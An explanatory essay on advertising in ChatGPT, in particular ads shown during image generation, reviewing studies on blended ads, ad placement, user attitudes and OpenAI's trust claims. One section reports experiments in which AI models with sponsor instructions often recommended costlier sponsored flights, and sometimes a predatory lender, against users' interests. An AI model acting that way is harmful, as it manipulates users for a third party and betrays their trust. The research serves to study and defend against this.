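Another result may apply better to ads shown during image generation. Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, and 30% to 39% kept the book, depending on the group. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, 3.2 points in the neutral chatbot group, and 1.2 points in the search page group, where the drop could be due to chance. People seem to mind discovering a commercial motive more in a chat than in a search engine, even if the chatbot didn't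 promote any books.

The experiment is more relevant to Sponsored Agents, the business-sponsored chatbots that OpenAI is testing as the destination for some ads, because these chatbots could argue for a product. Multi-image ads lead to a web page instead.

Other studies also suggest that people have trouble recognizing blended ads. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues instructed a chatbot to mention products "subtly and smoothly" and to adapt the promotion to the user's profile. The 179 participants often failed to recognize the ads and sometimes preferred answers with undisclosed ones, according to a summary by Ai, Liu and colleagues in *LLMAdBench* (2026).

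Software may be better than people at finding ads inside AI answers. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained programs to do this in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*. Their best detectors mostly kept working when the style of the ads changed, but simpler ones, which would be more practical on a phone, did not. Users don't need such software to see where a separate ad begins and ends.

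### Models with instructions to favor a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what 23 AI models do when a sponsor's interests conflict with the user's. Each model played an assistant on a travel site. Its system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything, included a request to prioritize certain airlines. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or another that cost little more than half as much.

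Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor. In a separate test with a user in financial trouble, GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory lender 71% of the time.

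Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the work with 12 models and found much the same pattern. They also found a simple defense, though it only helps people who already suspect they need it. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the share of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in ten openly available models and from 53% to zero in two from OpenAI.

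The exact percentages deserve some caution. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the sponsored rate was 4.7% because the model grading the answers reached its length limit before giving its verdicts. The written description of the original experiment contained no warning about this problem.

None of this shows that ChatGPT favors its advertisers. The researchers told the models who the sponsors were and asked the models to favor them, so the results show how often models follow such instructions. OpenAI says it keeps ads separate from the chat model, and a model that doesn't know who is advertising can't favor the advertiser.

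The tests show that the separation matters. They suggest that if OpenAI put sponsors into ChatGPT's instructions, the model would often promote them, and the experiment with books suggests that most users wouldn't notice. The promise of answer independence therefore depends on how OpenAI builds and runs the product, because the models don't reliably refuse such instructions. Neither team tested image generation, so we don't know how readily an image model would add a sponsor's soda to a picture of a picnic.

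### Where readers prefer an ad

Ai and colleagues studied where to put an ad in an answer that has to contain one, a narrower question than in the persuasion studies. They matched each of 258 real conversations with an ad and made four versions of the answer, with the ad before it, early in it, late in it or after it. They made each version with and without a "Sponsored" label. Twelve students and researchers compared the versions in pairs, making 18,576 judgments on matters such as how natural the text felt and which version they preferred overall.

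The table gives the scores for overall preference. Each column adds up to 1, so 0.25 everywhere would mean the position made no difference.

| Position of the ad | Labeled | Unlabeled |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.176 | 0.132 |
| Early in the answer | 0.208 | 0.235 |
| Late in the answer | 0.252 | 0.352 |
| After the answer | 0.364 | 0.281 |

Dividing one position's score by the sum of both positions' scores gives how often readers would prefer it, leaving ties aside. Labeled ads score 0.364 after the answer and 0.176 before it, so readers would prefer the ad at the end about 67% of the time (0.364 ÷ (0.364 + 0.176)).

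Readers preferred unlabeled ads late in the answer, where an ad can pass for part of the text, but they preferred labeled ads where they wouldn't interrupt the answer. This supports OpenAI's choice to put its standard ads below answers.

The dislike of ads at the top of text answers may not apply to image-generation ads, even though they also come before the result. Readers have to get past an ad at the top of a text answer to reach something they could already be reading. During image generation, there is no finished image to look at yet, and the ad disappears when there is one.

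The study can't settle this because, as Ai and colleagues say, it concerns ads placed within an existing answer, not a separate block of advertising. They also removed conversations that asked for drawing commands, so their data probably includes few or no requests for pictures.

### Ads between a question and its result

The experiments closest to the new format are in Rosendo-Rios and Shukla's *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026). They built a mock version of ChatGPT that showed an ad after the user submitted a question and before the results appeared.

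In one experiment, 208 people in Britain searched for discounts on clothes and saw an ad made of text, an image or a still from a video. Ratings of intrusiveness were similar for the three formats, at 4.13, 3.95 and 4.13 respectively, and the format made no clear difference to how people rated the search. This suggests that pictures don't necessarily bother people more than text does. But each participant saw only one ad, and an image-generation ad has four to six pictures.

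In another experiment, 228 people each did three searches and saw three unskippable video ads. The ads lasted 6 or 30 seconds. One group saw an ad between each question and its results, and a comparison group saw the ads before or after all the searches. The numbers are average ratings of the search experience, where higher is better.

| When the ads appeared | 6-second ads | 30-second ads |
|---|---|---|
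| Between question and results | 2.16 | 2.46 |
| Before or after all the searches | 2.85 | 1.94 |

People who had to sit through ads before each result gave better ratings when the ads were longer. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla suggest that a very short ad feels like an empty interruption, while a longer one has time to be interesting. If so, faster image generation could make ads more annoying by cutting them short.

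I would not put much weight on that prediction, because short ads that did not interfere with the searches got the best rating in the table.

These ads also caused the delay, whereas OpenAI's format fills a delay that already exists. Every participant in both experiments saw ads, so we can't tell from the results how much better people would have liked the search without any, which is the most important comparison for the new format.

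### What people say they want

People asked about ads in chatbot answers tend to dislike the idea. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 48 people from April 2025, ten months before ChatGPT had ads. Of those surveyed, 31 (64.6%) found such ads unacceptable and 2 (4.2%) found them acceptable. Even if the participants were a random sample of users, the margin of error on the 64.6% figure would be about 14 percentage points.

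When respondents explained their views, more than a third of the responses mentioned trust and objectivity, including the fear that hidden ads would influence people without their noticing. About a fifth raised false claims about products, and an eighth mentioned relevance and a smooth experience. Hidden influence and false claims are mainly dangers of blended ads, but the worry about relevance applies fully to ads shown during image generation, as the pet-food ad showed.

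People seem more willing to accept ads when they get something in return. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla also asked 306 Americans to imagine choosing a ChatGPT plan. When the only options were a limited free plan and a $20 subscription, 66% chose the free plan. When they added a free plan with ads and the latest AI, 70% chose that one. This choice resembles the one between ordinary Free and the Ads-Free option, although the imaginary plan with ads was more generous than the real one.

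A follow-up with about 300 people added a $10 plan with fewer ads, which is fairly close to Go. Participants rated its desirability at 35 on average, compared with about 52 for each of the free plans and 45 for the $20 subscription. Many people apparently accept either ads or a monthly fee but dislike having both. Both experiments were hypothetical, and people often choose differently when the choice is real.

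Larger surveys from 2026 are mostly about chatbots in general, not ads. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports Pew research that found about half of US adults use chatbots, and more people expect AI to hurt society than to help it. Ads are therefore arriving in a product that many people use without much trust in AI.

Fewer than a quarter of users make images with AI tools, according to *ChatGPT is the most popular AI tool for people in the US* (Hutchinson, 2026), which also draws on Pew's work. Many ChatGPT users may therefore rarely see an image-generation ad. A general survey about ads in ChatGPT would mostly measure opinions of the standard ads below answers, unless it included separate questions about image-generation ads.

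### What OpenAI has reported about trust

OpenAI has much better data than any of these researchers but has published very little. On March 26, about six weeks into the US test, it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that users dismissed ads at a low rate and that the ads were becoming more relevant.

It did not say what the trust metrics were. They could be survey answers or something indirect, such as how often people come back. It also did not describe a comparison group. The best one would be a random set of eligible users who saw no ads. Comparing users before and after the launch would be much weaker, because ChatGPT kept changing in other ways.

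The strength of OpenAI's evidence also depends on the missing numbers. Suppose seeing ads lowers trust by 5 points, but only a fifth of the people in OpenAI's data had seen one. The average would then fall by just 1 point, which a modest survey could easily miss. This is plausible because most eligible users saw no ad on a given day in March. If OpenAI instead compared millions of people who saw ads with millions who didn't, finding no difference would be strong evidence in its favor.

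A low dismissal rate is hard to interpret. People may leave an ad alone because they like it, because they don't care, or because they never noticed the menu. Whether the rate is low also depends on how often people click. If users dismissed 0.5% of ads and the click-through rate was 0.9%, there would be more than one dismissal for every two clicks.

The March figures also came more than six months before OpenAI began testing ads during image generation. Dismissals will be even less informative for these ads, because users who dislike an ad have little reason to open a menu and hide it when it is about to disappear.

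### The dispute over ads and trust

The critics' strongest argument is that ad income will gradually distort ChatGPT through many small decisions that each look reasonable. This argument holds even if ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers today.

Qiu and Mei describe today's separate ads as a restrained first generation. They set out four levels of commercial influence: naming a product, framing a subject, steering what the user does next, and shaping preferences over the long term. Each level is harder to detect than the one before, which makes it harder for users to discount.

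There is a precedent in publishing, where newspapers and magazines have long carried paid articles that look like journalism. Heineking and colleagues note that these articles work better when readers don't realize they are ads, and that some publishers have responded by keeping the labels but making them as inconspicuous as possible.

People may also tell chatbots things they would not type into a search engine. Someone might search for "divorce lawyer" but tell a chatbot the whole story of the marriage. In DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a third of users, and 56% of AI enthusiasts, reported telling chatbots things they keep from other people. The finding is easy to believe, though DuckDuckGo has an interest in it because it markets itself on privacy and runs a rival chatbot.

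*Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), an essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, adds that chatbots are persuasive, citing an analysis of 121 randomized trials in which AI was as good as people at changing attitudes and behavior. The essay raises the possibility that a model might slant a political answer toward a party that had paid. This is unlikely in ChatGPT for now because OpenAI accepts no political ads, but the concern about persuasion also applies to products.

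Anthropic's policy is to have no ads in Claude. According to Qiu and Mei, it has said that users will not see sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers, and that the answers will not include product placements the user didn't ask for. This policy removes the temptation to let ads affect answers, which OpenAI only promises to resist. It also gives Anthropic a selling point against OpenAI, and Anthropic could change it, just as Altman changed his mind about ads.

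In its reply, OpenAI points to separate systems, clear labels and wider access. Xu and colleagues, who have proposed their own system for chatbot ads, also favor keeping the ad apart from the writing of the answer, so the case for separation doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI. If the advertiser has already written the ad, a company can check it in advance, the chatbot can't add invented claims, and the ad is easy to label. As for access, the experiment with imaginary plans suggests that many people would accept ads in return for a better free service.

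OpenAI also argues that ads can be useful because people often use ChatGPT while comparing options or making a decision. This is more convincing for someone asking about strollers than for someone making a birthday card, who probably isn't deciding what to buy.

The objection about persuasion mostly doesn't apply to image-generation ads, because the user sees photos and a headline, much as in a magazine, and ChatGPT adds no sales talk. The objection would apply if OpenAI let sponsors put products into the generated pictures.

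The argument about gradual change applies in full. Running ads and answers on separate systems can keep advertisers from influencing answers, but it doesn't limit how many places OpenAI can show ads. Ads shown during image generation are a small example, since OpenAI at first kept ads away from generated images and could drop that rule without changing any answers.

Ads could also expose what someone has confided in a chatbot to people who can see the screen. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT about engagement rings and a week later uses it to make a birthday card while his girlfriend watches. If ads personalization is on, ChatGPT could show several large photos of rings while it generates the card. This would ruin the surprise, even though the jeweler would learn nothing about him and OpenAI would have kept its promise of conversation privacy. A standard ad could do the same, but people are probably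 more likely to gather around a screen to watch a picture appear than to read a text answer. Turning off personalization beforehand should prevent this.
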